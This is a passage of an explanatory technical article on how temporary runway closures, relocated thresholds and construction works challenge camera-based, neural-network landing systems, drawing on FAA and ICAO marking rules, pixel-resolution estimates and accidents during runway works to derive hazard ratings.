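# Runway closures, construction works and temporarily displaced thresholds in camera-based landing systems that use machine learning

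## How airports change for a time, and how a camera-based landing system finds a runway

A camera-based landing system uses images from a forward-facing camera to work out an aircraft's position relative to a runway. In recent designs, a runway detector, which is a neural network trained on many labelled images, finds the runway in the image. The rest of the system combines the detector's output with stored survey data. This works as long as the airport matches its survey, but airports regularly change for a while. Operators close runways, rebuild one end while aircraft keep landing on the other, and move the line beyond which aircraft may touch down. These time-limited departures from the published layout are called temporary configurations.

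### The 2026 works at Northern Colorado

Northern Colorado Regional Airport (FNL), in Loveland, went through several temporary configurations in one year. Its main runway was 100 ft (30 m) wide. The two cities that own the airport want scheduled airline flights back, which requires a 150 ft runway suitable for Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s, according to KUNC's *FNL runway widening project begins*, a local radio report from the first week of construction. Northern Colorado Regional Airport's *FNL Runway 15-33 Widening Project* (2026) gives a budget of $20.7 million for laying new pavement beside the old, replacing the lights and signs, and sealing and repainting the surface.

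The airport chose to rebuild one end at a time and keep the other open. In March it set out this schedule in Northern Colorado Regional Airport's *FNL Runway Pre-Construction Meeting Summary* (2026):

| Planned dates | Runway 15/33 |
|---|---|
| 1–2 June 2026 | Closed for temporary markings, signs and lights |
| 3 June–24 August | South part open, 0600–2000 |
| 25–26 August | Closed while crews change ends |
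| 27 August–6 November | North part open, 0600–2000 |
| 7–8 November | Closed to finish markings and lights |
| 9 November–2 May 2027 | Full length open day and night |
| 3 May–11 June 2027 | Full length open by day, closed 2000–0600 for grooving, sealing and paint |

The control tower was to stay open until midnight on twelve listed nights. The works began on the planned day, and *Widened FNL runway to reopen this weekend* (Heltzell, 2026) reported on 5 November that the widened runway was due to reopen that week.

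While one end was under construction, pilots could use 3,750 ft (1,143 m) of runway. The airport designed this short runway for aircraft with a wingspan of at most 79 ft (24 m) and an approach speed of at most 121 knots. It planned to switch off the instrument landing system (ILS), whose radio beams guide aircraft to the runway in cloud, and the PAPI, a row of lights beside the runway that shows pilots whether they are too high or too low. No published approach procedure would remain, according to the slides for the March briefing, Northern Colorado Regional Airport's *Runway 15/33 Widening* (2026). Pilots could fly only by visual rules. KUNC reported that some tenants had moved away, one to Chicago.

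The airport closed the runway every night while the tower was unstaffed because it wanted a controller to watch every landing. With only part of the runway available, it expected a higher risk of "incorrect assumptions or misjudgments", especially among visiting crews.

### Runway terms and official notices

The name 15/33 refers to one runway that can be used in both directions. A runway's number is its magnetic heading divided by ten and rounded, so aircraft landing on a heading of about 150° use Runway 15, and those landing the opposite way use Runway 33. Each direction has its own threshold, where the part of the runway available for landing begins. A displaced threshold lies further along the runway than the start of the pavement. The displacement can be temporary or permanent, and a permanent one is often there to keep landing aircraft clear of an obstacle.

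The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes displaced thresholds from relocated ones in *Airport Marking Aids and Signs*, part of its pilots' manual. Pavement behind a displaced threshold stays open for take-off in both directions and for the landing roll of aircraft arriving from the other end. Pavement behind a relocated threshold is closed, which shortens the runway in both directions. Northern Colorado's thresholds were relocated. The first phase moved the Runway 15 threshold south, and the second moved the Runway 33 threshold north. People use the two terms loosely, but the operating restrictions differ, so the FAA's *Partial Runway Construction Closure Checklist* (2020) tells air traffic staff to take care when an airport uses either type. In both cases, an approaching aircraft must not touch down before the new threshold.

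The touchdown zone is the stretch beyond the threshold where the wheels should meet the ground. On runways with full markings, pairs of white bars divide it into steps of 500 ft, and two broad stripes about 1,000 ft past the threshold give pilots a point to aim at. These distances are all measured from the threshold, so if the threshold moves and the old paint stays, the old aiming point is off by the distance the threshold moved.

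Airports also publish four declared distances, the runway lengths they officially state to be available: the take-off run; the take-off distance, which may include clear ground beyond the runway's end; the accelerate-stop distance, for a take-off that the pilot abandons; and the landing distance. Works may shorten some of these distances but not others. Suppose an 8,000 ft runway has a threshold displaced by 1,000 ft. Its take-off run is 8,000 ft and its landing distance is 7,000 ft. If works then close the first 600 ft, the take-off run falls to 7,400 ft, but a landing aircraft may still have its 7,000 ft if the safety margin between the works and the threshold is large enough. The FAA's *Airport Construction Frequently Asked Questions* makes the same point without numbers. At Northern Colorado, by contrast, all four distances fell to 3,750 ft.

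Pilots learn of such changes from a NOTAM, an official notice of a temporary or recent change at an airport or in airspace. When an airport relocates a threshold, its operator should issue a NOTAM that identifies the closed part of the runway. In the FAA's example, "10/28 W 900 CLSD" means the western 900 ft of Runway 10/28 is closed.

Aviation authorities worldwide publish permanent changes on common dates 28 days apart, under a scheme known as AIRAC (Aeronautical Information Regulation and Control), and suppliers of navigation databases release new editions on the same schedule. Preparing a change takes longer than one cycle. The FAA's checklist allows more than 60 days for a new airport diagram if survey information is missing, and 18 to 24 months for a published instrument procedure. The FAA recommends that closures start on a publication date, and it relies on NOTAMs where the charts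 do not match the runway. Northern Colorado's first phase was to last 86 days, about three cycles, so a database edition could in principle have recorded it. Editions 28 days apart could not keep up with a two-day closure or a runway that closes every evening.

Pilots and controllers can lack correct information even when an airport moves a threshold on a chart revision date. The Flight Safety Foundation has described a case at Chicago O'Hare in which the airport relocated the threshold of Runway 28 on such a date, one day earlier than first planned. The correct NOTAMs were in force and one of the pilots' charts included information about the works, but the airport diagram did not. The placards in the control tower showed the wrong starting date, and the controller on duty did not know that the threshold had moved.

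### From image to pose

Camera-based landing systems usually have three stages. The Swiss company Daedalean built one such system and flew it in Florida in March 2021 with FAA researchers on board. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes it in detail. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) presents a public set of runway images, tests detectors on it, and adopts the same architecture.

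Daedalean's system starts by detecting runways. A camera under the wing takes six pictures a second, each of about 12 megapixels. The runway detector draws a box around each runway it finds, and conventional software tracks the boxes from one picture to the next. The pilot or the flight plan determines which runway to land on.

The system then cuts out a 128-by-128-pixel crop around the chosen runway, and a second network extracts the runway's geometry from it. Bougacha and colleagues describe this stage as finding the four corners and certain contour lines. Balduzzi and colleagues decided against relying on corners alone, because trees can hide them and they drop out of view once the aircraft has passed the threshold. A small error in a corner's position can also cause a large error in the computed height, because it changes the angle between the runway's two sides, on which the height depends.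 Their network instead outputs six numbers: the two image coordinates of the vanishing point, where the runway's sides would meet if extended; three angles that describe how the runway lies in the picture; and the distance in pixels from the vanishing point to the threshold.

The last stage is ordinary geometry. It turns the six numbers into a pose, the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway. A single camera cannot supply the scale. In a simple camera model, a runway of width $W$ at distance $d$ appears in the image with width

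$$w = \frac{fW}{d},$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. A runway twice as wide and twice as far away therefore looks the same. To settle the matter the system looks up $W$ in its runway database, the onboard table of runway coordinates, widths and slopes. Daedalean's software also takes the slope from there, to correct the height and the glide path, and a filter then smooths the successive estimates.

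Balduzzi and colleagues note that an observer can check much of this by eye. If the edges that the system draws line up with the runway in the picture, the pose must be correct, provided the database is right. In one Florida approach, the database listed the runway's width slightly wrong, and the system estimated the aircraft's position as a little too near and too low, although the glide path angle stayed within 0.3° of the reference. At Northern Colorado, the runway width in the database changes by half, from 100 ft to 150 ft.

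Daedalean designed its system for private flying in daylight and clear weather, and flew the prototype on a Cessna 182, a light aircraft well inside the limits on wingspan and approach speed. Northern Colorado still admitted such flights during the works, with the ILS and the PAPI switched off. One aim of the project was to find out whether a camera could stand in when other landing aids fail. A pilot would therefore have had most reason to use such a system during the works, when its stored data were least likely to be right.

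### Operating conditions and false positives

Developers limit their claims for a learned component by defining an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions under which it should work. The ODD in *LARD 2.0* covers the approach from 6,000 m to 280 m before the threshold, in good weather, with the aircraft within 3° of the centreline to either side and on a descent path between 1.8° and 5.2°. The runway must also have a "piano", the row of painted stripes at the threshold, but none of these conditions requires the runway to be open. A temporary runway can be correctly marked and still have no piano. Under the FAA's marking standards, a runway for visual approaches needs threshold stripes only if international airliners use it, and Northern Colorado's short runway was for visual approaches only.

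A false positive is a detection where there is nothing to detect. Between airports, Daedalean's system briefly tracked a river whose two bridges resembled the ends of a runway, which was clearly an error. In other cases, whether a detection is a false positive depends on what the people who label the images have decided to count. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector only on runways inside their ODD, and another on these plus runways slightly outside it. They scored the same detections in two ways, using mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the labelled runways and adds fewer false ones. The first detector led by 0.70 to 0.63 when only runways inside the ODD counted as correct, and the second led by 0.69 to 0.65 when runways slightly outside it also counted.

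A closed runway is the hardest case, because it can look just like an open one, and a detector that draws a box around it has done what it was trained to do. The runway database and the training images both record an earlier state of the airport. Bougacha and colleagues found that the public table of runway corners they started from was usually a few metres out, and could be further out where airports had renewed their markings. They also discarded images in which the threshold markings were missing or badly degraded, which would tend to remove any runway that was under repair when the satellite passed. More recent data would help with these problems, but whether a runway is open today is a legal and operational fact, decided by the airport's operator and announced in a NOTAM. It can change from day to day: according to the Flathead Beacon's *Glacier Park Airport Runway to Close on Weekdays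 Starting July 6* (2026), that Montana airport planned to shut its main runway from Monday evening to Friday morning for four weeks and reopen it every weekend. It can also change within minutes. Northern Colorado's short runway was open at 7:55 p.m. and closed at 8:05 p.m., with the same pavement and paint, and the airport's plan provided a lighted cross to mark the closure. The FAA warns pilots that a temporarily closed runway may have no visual indication at all, in which case no detector can tell from the image that it is closed.

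## What closures, works and moved thresholds look like from the approach

How much of a temporary configuration a camera can see depends on what airport staff put on the pavement and how large it looks from a shallow approach. Most countries base their airport rules on *Annex 14 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2022), a set of standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations' aviation agency. American airports use two FAA circulars, *Standards for Airport Markings* (2020) and, for construction, *Operational Safety on Airports During Construction* (2017).

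Neither set of rules binds every airport. A country can depart from an ICAO standard by notifying a difference, and ICAO's governing bodies have repeatedly complained that countries send these notices late or let them go out of date, according to ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 18 to Annex 14, Volume I* (2025). In the United States, both circulars are compulsory for projects that use federal airport grants. A small airfield with no airline service and no federal grants may ignore them, though the FAA recommends following them. The rules below therefore describe a well-marked site, and a detector will also encounter sites that are marked less well.

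### Full and overnight closures

The FAA gives airport operators two ways to mark a temporarily closed runway. The preferred one is a raised, lighted cross at each end. The other is a flat yellow cross at each end, laid over the runway numbers, or just off the end of the runway if the works require it. Crews usually make the flat cross from plywood or fabric so they can remove it later. They can add a 6-inch black border to make it stand out against the white paint.

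The lighted cross stands on or near the runway numbers and faces approaching aircraft. The FAA wants crews to use it day and night and to keep it lit whenever it is on the runway. Crews must use it when night work requires the runway lights to be on, because the runway would otherwise look open. If the cross would stand in the safety area of a neighbouring open runway (the cleared ground that protects aircraft that land short or run off), crews move it further down the closed runway and lay a flat cross over the numbers. A system that searches only the first few metres of pavement could then miss the lighted cross.

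A temporarily closed runway keeps every painted feature that a runway detector has learned to recognize, with a cross added at each end. For a permanent closure, but not a temporary one, the FAA requires crews to remove the threshold stripes, numbers, aiming point and touchdown-zone bars, and to add a cross every 1,000 ft.

Overnight closures differ mainly in the runway lights. Crews normally disconnect them so that nobody can switch them on, and camera images from the approach then show a dark strip with at most one lit cross at the near end. If crews need the lights for maintenance such as clearing snow, the images show a lit runway with a cross. An overnight closure can also start before dark, as at Northern Colorado, where the evening closing time fell before sunset in June.

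The FAA's flat cross is always yellow and comes in two sizes. The smaller has two arms 60 ft (18 m) long and 10 ft wide, though crews may narrow the arms to 8 ft for a temporary closure. The larger fills a rectangle 48 ft wide and 120 ft long (14.6 by 36.6 m), with arms 6 ft wide. The FAA prefers the larger one for permanent closures because pilots on final approach see it more easily. A temporary cross may be either size.

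Outside the United States the cross may be white, as ICAO's rules of the air (2005) allow a single contrasting colour, yellow or white. The commonly quoted size of the ICAO runway cross, 14.5 by 36 m, matches the FAA's larger pattern to within a metre, but anyone approving a detector should take the figure from the current text of Annex 14.

ICAO's Amendment 18 to Annex 14, applicable from 27 November 2025, covers lighting for closed runways, signs for unserviceable areas and threshold markings. Part of it responds to a finding by Australia's transport accident investigator (ATSB, 2025) that Annex 14 had no standard signs or other visual aids to warn crews that the runway length available for take-off had temporarily changed. Such signs are for crews about to take off, so they will do little for a camera on approach. The new lighting provisions could matter more, but few training images taken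 before 2026 will show lights installed under them.

### Closed ends and displaced thresholds

Relocated and displaced thresholds look different from the air as well as having different legal effects. The table gives the FAA's rules for each.

| | One end closed (relocated threshold) | Displaced threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Paint before the threshold | Yellow chevrons; crews remove or cover the old markings | White arrows and arrowheads; crews remove the old markings |
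| Paint at the threshold | White bar and runway number | White bar and runway number |
| Edge lights before the threshold | Disconnected or covered | Red towards approaching aircraft; yellow, or white on visual runways, the other way |
| Approach lights at that end | Off | Off |
| PAPI | Moved or off | Moved or off |
| Cross | None | None |

The last row is the one most likely to mislead a developer, because American and international practice differ. The FAA does not use a cross on a runway that is open for part of its length. ICAO's rules of the air allow crosses on "parts" of runways and taxiways to mark an area unfit for aircraft. A shortened runway might therefore have chevrons at its closed end in the United States and a cross in another country. A system that treats any cross as a sign that the whole runway is closed will wrongly reject the runway with the cross. A system trained only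 on American images may have had no examples of a cross on a runway in use.

Closed ends and displaced thresholds also differ in where the new threshold can be. A closed end generally extends to a taxiway, so that departing aircraft can enter at the new start of the runway without taxiing back along it. A displaced threshold can be anywhere, since the pavement behind it stays in use. Construction will mostly produce closed ends. If people or machines have to work inside the safety area at a usable end of the runway, the FAA forbids a displaced threshold unless aircraft stop flying towards the works, and tells the airport to close that end instead.

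Some of the old paint can remain when a threshold moves. Crews must remove the aiming point, but the touchdown-zone bars beyond the new threshold may stay, although their distances were measured from the old one. Crews need not respace the centreline dashes on a runway used for visual approaches. Removing paint can also leave traces, because the cleaned pavement is a different shade from the pavement around it. The FAA therefore tells crews to clean the gaps between stripes and numbers too. Otherwise the cleaned patch looks like a marking of the same shape to a pilot, and it would to a network trained on such shapes.

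The new paint can also be fainter than the old. The FAA lets crews apply paint for temporary markings at a non-standard rate, though the markings must still have standard dimensions. It also recommends against the glass beads that make permanent paint shine in an aircraft's landing lights. Where crews cannot paint the pavement, they may lay white bars and yellow arrowheads on the ground outside both edges of the runway. A detector that looks for the threshold between the runway's edges will miss these markers. At quiet airports, and for changes that last days rather than weeks, the FAA may waive some of these requirements.

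If a lit runway's temporary threshold will be used at night or in poor visibility, the threshold needs lights. The FAA accepts battery, solar or portable ones. On an unlit runway, crews may add raised reflective markers that look green from the approach. The PAPI is expensive to move, so airports decide whether to move it or switch it off based partly on how long the works will last.

### Narrowed runways, barriers and machines

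The FAA's construction circular sets out markings for closed runways, closed ends and displaced thresholds, but none for a runway that is open at less than its full width. Crews may temporarily shift a taxiway's centreline and edge lines, but on a runway they have only general permission to remove or cover markings, including edge stripes. Under the FAA's marking standards, the number of threshold stripes depends on the runway's width, so after the width changes, the number is wrong until crews repaint the stripes. New pavement beside an old runway, as at Northern Colorado, also creates two plausible edges in the image: the old one and the new line where asphalt meets grass. A later section covers how choosing the wrong edge affects the computed position.

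Barriers are a weak cue. The FAA bans barricades from the safety area of any open runway and limits those next to it to a height of 18 inches (46 cm), not counting lights and flags. Barricades can have gaps between them, as long as the gaps are narrower than the wingspan of the smallest aircraft they are meant to keep out. They have red lights for night and poor visibility. The FAA has also approved black-on-orange construction signs, but they are meant for taxiing pilots.

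Machines are a better cue when they stand on the pavement, but they are rarely there outside working hours. Contractors may not leave idle equipment on a closed runway unless it is specialised and too hard to set up again, and they must light it well if it stays overnight. A closed runway can therefore be empty all weekend. The FAA may also permit construction in the object-free area, a wider zone around the safety area, while the runway is open, so a camera can see excavators working near an open runway.

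Contractors need an FAA determination before using cranes and other tall equipment. Work under the approach path can lead an airport to move a threshold, and a crane or a pile of soil could hide a runway corner as trees do.

### How many pixels a cross covers

Pilots have better eyesight than the cameras that detectors commonly use. Take an image 1,024 pixels wide with a 60° field of view. Its focal length in pixels is

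$$f = \frac{1024/2}{\tan 30^\circ} \approx 887.$$

An object of width $W$ at distance $d$ covers $fW/d$ pixels, as before. For a flat object of length $L$ along the runway, only the part that faces the camera counts, so its height in the image is about

$$h \approx \frac{f\,L\sin\theta}{d},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle at which the line of sight meets the ground. At 3° the sine is 0.052, and the larger FAA cross, 36.6 m long, appears no taller than an upright board of 1.9 m at the same distance. The next table gives sizes as width by height in pixels. The smaller flat cross has its arms at 45° to the centreline. The upright cross is assumed to be 4 m square; the real size should come from the manufacturer or from the equipment specification, FAA's *AC 150/5345-55A* (2007).

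| Distance to the cross | Larger flat cross | Smaller flat cross | Upright cross, 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 m | 2.2 × 0.3 | 2.2 × 0.1 | 0.6 × 0.6 |
| 3,000 m | 4.3 × 0.6 | 4.5 × 0.2 | 1.2 × 1.2 |
| 1,000 m | 13 × 1.7 | 13 × 0.7 | 3.5 × 3.5 |
| 500 m | 26 × 3.4 | 27 × 1.4 | 7.1 × 7.1 |

Even these figures overstate how visible the flat cross is, because most of the rectangle around it is bare runway. The arms of the larger pattern cover about a quarter of that rectangle. At 3,000 m, all of the pattern's yellow paint would fill roughly 0.6 of a pixel, and the camera spreads that over four or five pixels, which get most of their light from the pavement and the white numbers.

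An image needs at least three rows of pixels to show an X, with the arms apart, then together, then apart again. In practice, the larger cross reaches three rows at about 750 m. The simple calculation, which assumes a 3° line to the cross, gives about 570 m. But pilots normally aim about 300 m past the threshold, while the cross lies on the numbers, so the aircraft is higher above the cross than that line would suggest. At 1,000 m the angle is nearer 3.7° and the cross is about 2.1 rows tall. At 750 m, an aircraft flying at 121 knots, the fastest approach speed that Northern Colorado planned for, would be some 50 m above the ground and 12 seconds from the cross. A detector may well need more than three rows.

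The upright cross is not foreshortened, so a 4 m one spans three pixel rows at about 1,200 m. It is also lit, and a lamp can brighten a pixel even if it fills only a small part of it, which thin yellow paint cannot do. A camera can therefore register the lighted cross long before it can resolve its shape. Until then, the cross appears as a bright spot near the runway's end, where threshold and runway-end lights may also be on. The FAA developed a prototype in the 1980s and asked test pilots how well it worked, but their comments are a poor guide to what a camera with a fixed exposure would record.

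A temporary threshold is even harder to see. Its white bar is 10 ft (3 m) deep, and on a 100 ft runway at 1,000 m it is 27 pixels wide but only 0.14 of a pixel row high. The runway numbers beyond it are 60 ft long and cover less than one row. Until the aircraft is close, the clearest sign of a moved threshold may be the absence of markings such as the old stripes, which depends on how thoroughly the construction crew removed them.

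One pixel of the example camera spans nearly four arcminutes, while normal human eyesight resolves about one. A 4,096-pixel image with the same field of view would match the pilot's eyesight and multiply every figure in the table by four. Daedalean's 12-megapixel camera was in that class, depending on its lens. The gain disappears if the software shrinks the image before the network processes it.

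### Whether a missing cross means an open runway

What a closed runway looks like from the approach depends largely on when the airport may leave out the cross, and the two FAA circulars differ slightly on this. The construction circular calls for a cross at each end of a temporarily closed runway. The circular on marking standards lets the airport operator decide whether pilots need any visual indication, based on the reason for the closure, its duration, the airfield layout, and the hours of the control tower and construction crews. The FAA's warning to pilots about unmarked closures lists nearly the same reasons and refers pilots to the NOTAMs and the recorded airport information broadcast.

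The ICAO text reproduced in *closed marking*, a glossary entry from Brazil's aviation regulator, ANAC, says that a closed marking "shall be displayed" on a permanently closed runway. For temporary closures, the British military rule *RA 3519* uses only "should" and lets the aerodrome operator omit the marking when the closure is short and users get adequate warning. The rule does not specify how short in minutes or hours, and the warning may be a radio call, which a camera cannot receive.

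Under FAA rules, some closures have no cross by design, including every closed runway end and every displaced threshold. A runway permanently converted into a taxiway also never gets a cross, because aircraft still use the pavement. For closures of only 10 to 15 minutes, the FAA asks crews to block the taxiways that lead to the runway, which stops aircraft on the ground but gives approaching aircraft no sign of the closure.

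A little probability shows how much a missing cross is worth. Let $m$ be the share of full closures in which the operator puts out a cross, and $s$ the chance that the camera system recognises a cross that is there. If the system never reports a cross on an open runway, then seeing none changes the odds that the runway is closed by the factor

$$\frac{P(\text{no cross seen}\mid\text{closed})}{P(\text{no cross seen}\mid\text{open})} = 1 - ms.$$

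Suppose, for illustration, that operators mark 80% of closures and the system recognises half of the crosses at 1,000 m. The factor is then 0.6, so failing to detect a cross lowers the odds of closure from 1 in 100 to 0.6 in 100. With perfect recognition the factor would be 0.2. At 3,000 m, $s$ is probably close to zero for a flat cross, so the factor is close to 1 and failing to detect a cross is almost no evidence that the runway is open. Better cameras can raise $s$, but $m$ depends on the habits of airport operators, and for a closed end in the United States it is zero. A developer who wants to rely on $m$ would have to measure it.

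A landing system should never treat a runway as open for landing because it detects no closure cross. At short range, the absence of a cross might slightly lower the alarm level at airports where the developer knows how closures are marked.

A cross that the camera detects is much stronger evidence, provided the system assigns it to the right pavement. Crosses also mark closed taxiways. Where a permanently closed runway intersects an open one, the FAA asks for a cross on the closed runway close to each side of the open one, so an aircraft landing normally on the open runway has a yellow cross in view on each side of it.

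## Deciding which errors matter: accidents during runway works and the requirement they imply

A camera on approach will miss some runway closures, and others have no visible sign for it to detect. Whoever specifies a landing system therefore has to decide which errors are acceptable, and the accident record is a reasonable place to start. The record is small and includes more take-offs than landings. Of the cases below, only Mexico City in 1979 involved a landing on a closed runway.

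### Mexico City, 1979

Western Airlines Flight 2605, a DC-10 with 88 people on board, reached Mexico City before dawn on 31 October 1979. The airport had two parallel runways, 23 Left and 23 Right. A NOTAM of 19 October had closed 23 Left until further notice for resurfacing, but only 23 Left had an ILS, and controllers kept using it. They cleared the crew to follow its beams towards the closed runway and expected them to move across to 23 Right once they could see it, a manoeuvre called a sidestep. The pilots had no chart that showed the sidestep, and the controllers did not describe it in phrases American pilots would have recognised.

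Both pilots knew that 23 Left was closed, and they had landed on 23 Right earlier in the works. Controllers told them four times that they would land on 23 Right. On the cockpit recording, the pilots agree that 23 Right is their runway while the aircraft is still heading for 23 Left, and the captain notices the error only in the last seconds. Ground fog hid the runway, so pavement markings could have done little to help. The left wheels touched down on the grass beside 23 Left and the right wheels on its shoulder. The crew applied power to climb away, but about three seconds after touchdown the right landing gear hit a truck carrying ten tons of earth. Seventy-two people on board and the truck's driver died.

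The official report and the US pilots' union gave different accounts of how the aircraft reached the closed runway. According to the report, it followed the path to 23 Right for most of the approach and drifted left at about 600 ft. The union argued that the crew had misunderstood the sidestep and only had to keep flying straight to reach the closed runway. If the union was right, the ILS worked correctly and guided the aircraft there.

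The accident shows that a crew can know about a closure, hear the correct runway named four times, and still follow accurate guidance to the wrong one. We can't infer from it what a runway detector would have detected, because no published camera-based system covers a landing in fog before sunrise.

### Take-offs towards works at Taipei, Manchester and Melbourne

On 31 October 2000 the crew of Singapore Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747, prepared to take off from runway 05 Left at Taipei, at night and in heavy rain from a typhoon. They turned onto the parallel 05 Right, part of which the airport had closed for construction, and began their take-off believing they were on 05 Left. A NOTAM had announced the works and the crew knew about them. The aircraft hit concrete barriers and construction machines, and 83 of the 179 people on board died. Taiwanese investigators found that the airport should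 have placed closure markings beside the works, but that international standards did not require any near the threshold, where the crew lined up. They could not establish whether the edge lights of 05 Right were on.

In July 2003, a Boeing 737 at Manchester took off towards vehicles whose crews were removing rubber from the far end of the runway. A rise in the runway hid them from the cockpit. The pilots had the NOTAM, the recorded airport information and a controller's message about the reduced distance, but they did not realise the runway was shortened until they were close to take-off speed. The aircraft passed within 56 ft (17 m) of a vehicle.

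The best documented case is Melbourne, described in the ATSB's *Runway excursions on take-off* (2025). Each night in September 2023, contractors resurfaced the northern end of Runway 34, which left 2,089 m of its usual 3,657 m. A Malaysia Airlines A330 took off from the shortened runway on 7 September, and a Bamboo Airways 787 did so on 18 September. Both crews had calculated their engine thrust for the full length. Both aircraft left the ground beyond the temporary end of the runway, inside the 450 m safety zone that separated it from the works. The A330 crossed the edge of the works at about 23 ft (7 m) and the 787 at about 15 ft (4.5 m), with people working below. Jet blast struck lights and marker cones. One worker reported a stress-related injury, but nobody was physically injured.

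Both crews had received the correct NOTAM. For the Malaysia Airlines pilots, it was the fifth of ten runway notices. For the Bamboo Airways pilots, it was the sixth of nineteen airport notices, and their dispatcher's covering email indicated that no special NOTAMs applied. The Malaysia Airlines pilots also listened to a recording that gave the reduced runway length, but they wrote down the weather and not the length. They knew that works were under way and talked about being careful, but thought the works would not affect their departure.

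The lights and signs complied with Australian standards. The airport put six temporary lights at the new runway end, in two groups of three with a gap between them, and a row of low-intensity lights across the edge of the works. It switched off the centreline lights and covered the sign at the runway entrance that normally shows the take-off distance, but was not required to put up another with the reduced distance. The ATSB concluded that the pilots could probably have detected the lights at the works, but that these were not designed to show that the runway had been shortened. Without other aids, crews faced "a visual image almost identical to that of a normal runway".

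These three cases concern take-off, so they bear only indirectly on landing perception. A pilot starting a take-off looks along the pavement from a few metres up, with the works perhaps two kilometres away, whereas a camera on approach looks down at the near end of the runway. The cases do show that a notice can reach the cockpit without changing what the crew does. In a similar case, Air Canada Flight 759 almost landed on an occupied taxiway at San Francisco in 2017 while a parallel runway was closed. A later section discusses how its crew missed the notice.

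People at Melbourne called the project "displaced threshold works", and the recording that the Bamboo Airways crew heard announced Runway 34 "with displaced threshold for all operations". The threshold of Runway 34 had not moved, because the closed part was at the far end. Software that took the recording literally would have moved the wrong threshold. Pilots make related mistakes. Before the works, the airport had reviewed an earlier Australian investigation into two events in which pilots misread which end of a runway was affected.

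### Four failure conditions

Safety engineers define a failure condition by its effect on the aircraft. Four failure conditions seem to matter for a camera-based landing system during runway works.

The system may guide an aircraft to a closed runway. Its pose estimate can still be exact, because the detector has found a real runway whose geometry matches the runway database. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that this match limits false positives to objects close to an actual runway, which helps prevent the system from mistaking rivers and roads for runways. A closed runway still passes the match, because the database includes it and has no field for whether it is open.

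Guidance to the old threshold is a different error, since the runway may be open. Balduzzi and colleagues define the threshold as the end of the runway closest to the aircraft, which excludes a threshold partway along the runway. At Melbourne, the works took up roughly the northernmost 1,100 m of pavement. An aircraft landing from the north, on Runway 16, would normally aim about 300 m past the threshold. If its landing system still used the old threshold, it would have aimed for a point inside the works, more than a kilometre short of where the usable runway began.

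The system may also guide an aircraft to a runway with equipment on it. This can happen even when the runway is open, if a vehicle has strayed onto it or machines are standing beyond a temporary end. An aircraft landing on Runway 34 at Melbourne would have been guided correctly to the right threshold, but would have had 43% less runway than the survey showed. The system described by Balduzzi and colleagues has functions that detect a runway, compute guidance and monitor the system's own health, but none that search the pavement for objects.

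In the last condition, the system rejects an open runway. It might mistake a cross on an intersecting runway for one on the runway ahead, or reject a properly marked temporary threshold because it has no painted stripes. Measures against the other three conditions will tend to make this one more frequent.

### How severe each one is, with a pilot and without

Balduzzi and colleagues include two hazard tables, one for a system that advises a pilot and one for an aircraft that lands itself. The first assumes daylight and good visibility, and they offer the second only as an example. Both use the usual aviation scale of Minor, Major, Hazardous and Catastrophic. The tables do not list the four conditions under the names used here, so the comparison below uses the closest entry for each.

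| Failure condition | Closest entry | Pilot watching | No pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance to a closed runway | Wrong guidance, no alert | Major | Catastrophic |
| Guidance to the old threshold | Wrong guidance, no alert | Major | Catastrophic |
| Guidance to a runway with equipment on it | Wrong guidance, no alert | Major | Catastrophic |
| Rejection of an open runway | Runway missed, or guidance lost | Minor | Minor, or Hazardous if guidance stops and no other system notices |

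Balduzzi and colleagues' categories of error fit a closed runway poorly. They call guidance incorrect when the pose is wrong by more than the requirements allow, or when the stated uncertainty does not justify the error. Their fault tree for wrong guidance without an alert has branches for a wrong runway, an object that is not a runway, wrong dimensions in the database and a wrong choice by the crew. Accurate guidance to the runway the crew intended, when that runway is closed, fits none of these categories unless one stretches "wrong runway" to cover it.

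Wrong guidance with a pilot on board is rated Major rather than worse because the pilot is expected to see erratic behaviour, correct the path and land by other means. For a false positive, the crew compares the small picture on the display with the runway outside. Neither check works on a closed runway without a cross, because the guidance is steady and the outline on the display matches the runway in the windscreen. If anything, the steady guidance would reinforce a crew's mistaken belief that they are in the right place. An assessor should probably rate this condition higher than Major with a pilot on board, unless the pilot has another dependable way of learning that the runway is closed.

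If the system guides the aircraft to the old threshold, the pilot has somewhat more to go on, because the guidance will disagree with the new white bar and numbers if they are legible. Large machines on the runway are the easiest to notice in clear daylight. A landing crew can also climb away until quite late, whereas the Melbourne crews were quickly losing the chance to abandon their takeoffs. The A330's captain saw that the end lights were very close, but was worried about stopping at that speed and did not want to startle the first officer by adding thrust. At Mexico City, the crew tried to climb away about a second after touchdown, when the truck was about two seconds away.

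The outcome also depends on the state of the runway. Landing on an empty, sound runway that closed ten minutes ago may harm nobody, while landing on excavated pavement or hitting a loaded truck can destroy the aircraft. Since the system cannot distinguish these cases, the assessor has to assume the worst credible one. Melbourne Airport did this for its shortened runway, rating the worst outcome "catastrophic". It put the likelihood at less than once in ten years, the lowest step on its scale, but the two take-offs happened eleven days apart.

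Without a pilot, the Catastrophic rating seems right for the first three conditions, but the suggested remedy is incomplete. Balduzzi and colleagues call for an independent monitor that checks the guidance against other sensors, mainly to stop the aircraft flying into the ground. Satellite positioning and a radio altimeter would detect a wrong pose estimate, but on an approach to a closed runway they would agree with the camera, because its position estimate would be correct. The monitor therefore also needs data on whether the runway is open.

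Rejecting an open runway appears to have mild consequences in the tables, and the reason given for the pilotless ratings is that the aircraft has another way to land. That may not be true during works. Northern Colorado had no ILS or published approach during its works, so an aircraft without a pilot would have had to fly elsewhere, which is a minor matter only with enough fuel. Frequent false rejections also do gradual harm, because pilots learn to ignore a system that keeps rejecting good runways.

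These ratings help determine how rigorously a developer must work. Aviation standards grade that rigour from A, the strictest, to E. Balduzzi and colleagues assign runway detection level D both with and without a pilot, and assign guidance and monitoring level C with a pilot and A without. Level D makes sense if the worst a detector can do is miss a runway. If a developer also relies on the detector to tell closed runways from open ones, the detector's mistakes become Catastrophic in a pilotless aircraft, and level D is no longer defensible.

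### What the published ODDs promise

Developers could avoid much of this by declaring closed runways outside the ODD. Three published ODDs for runway detection differ on the point.

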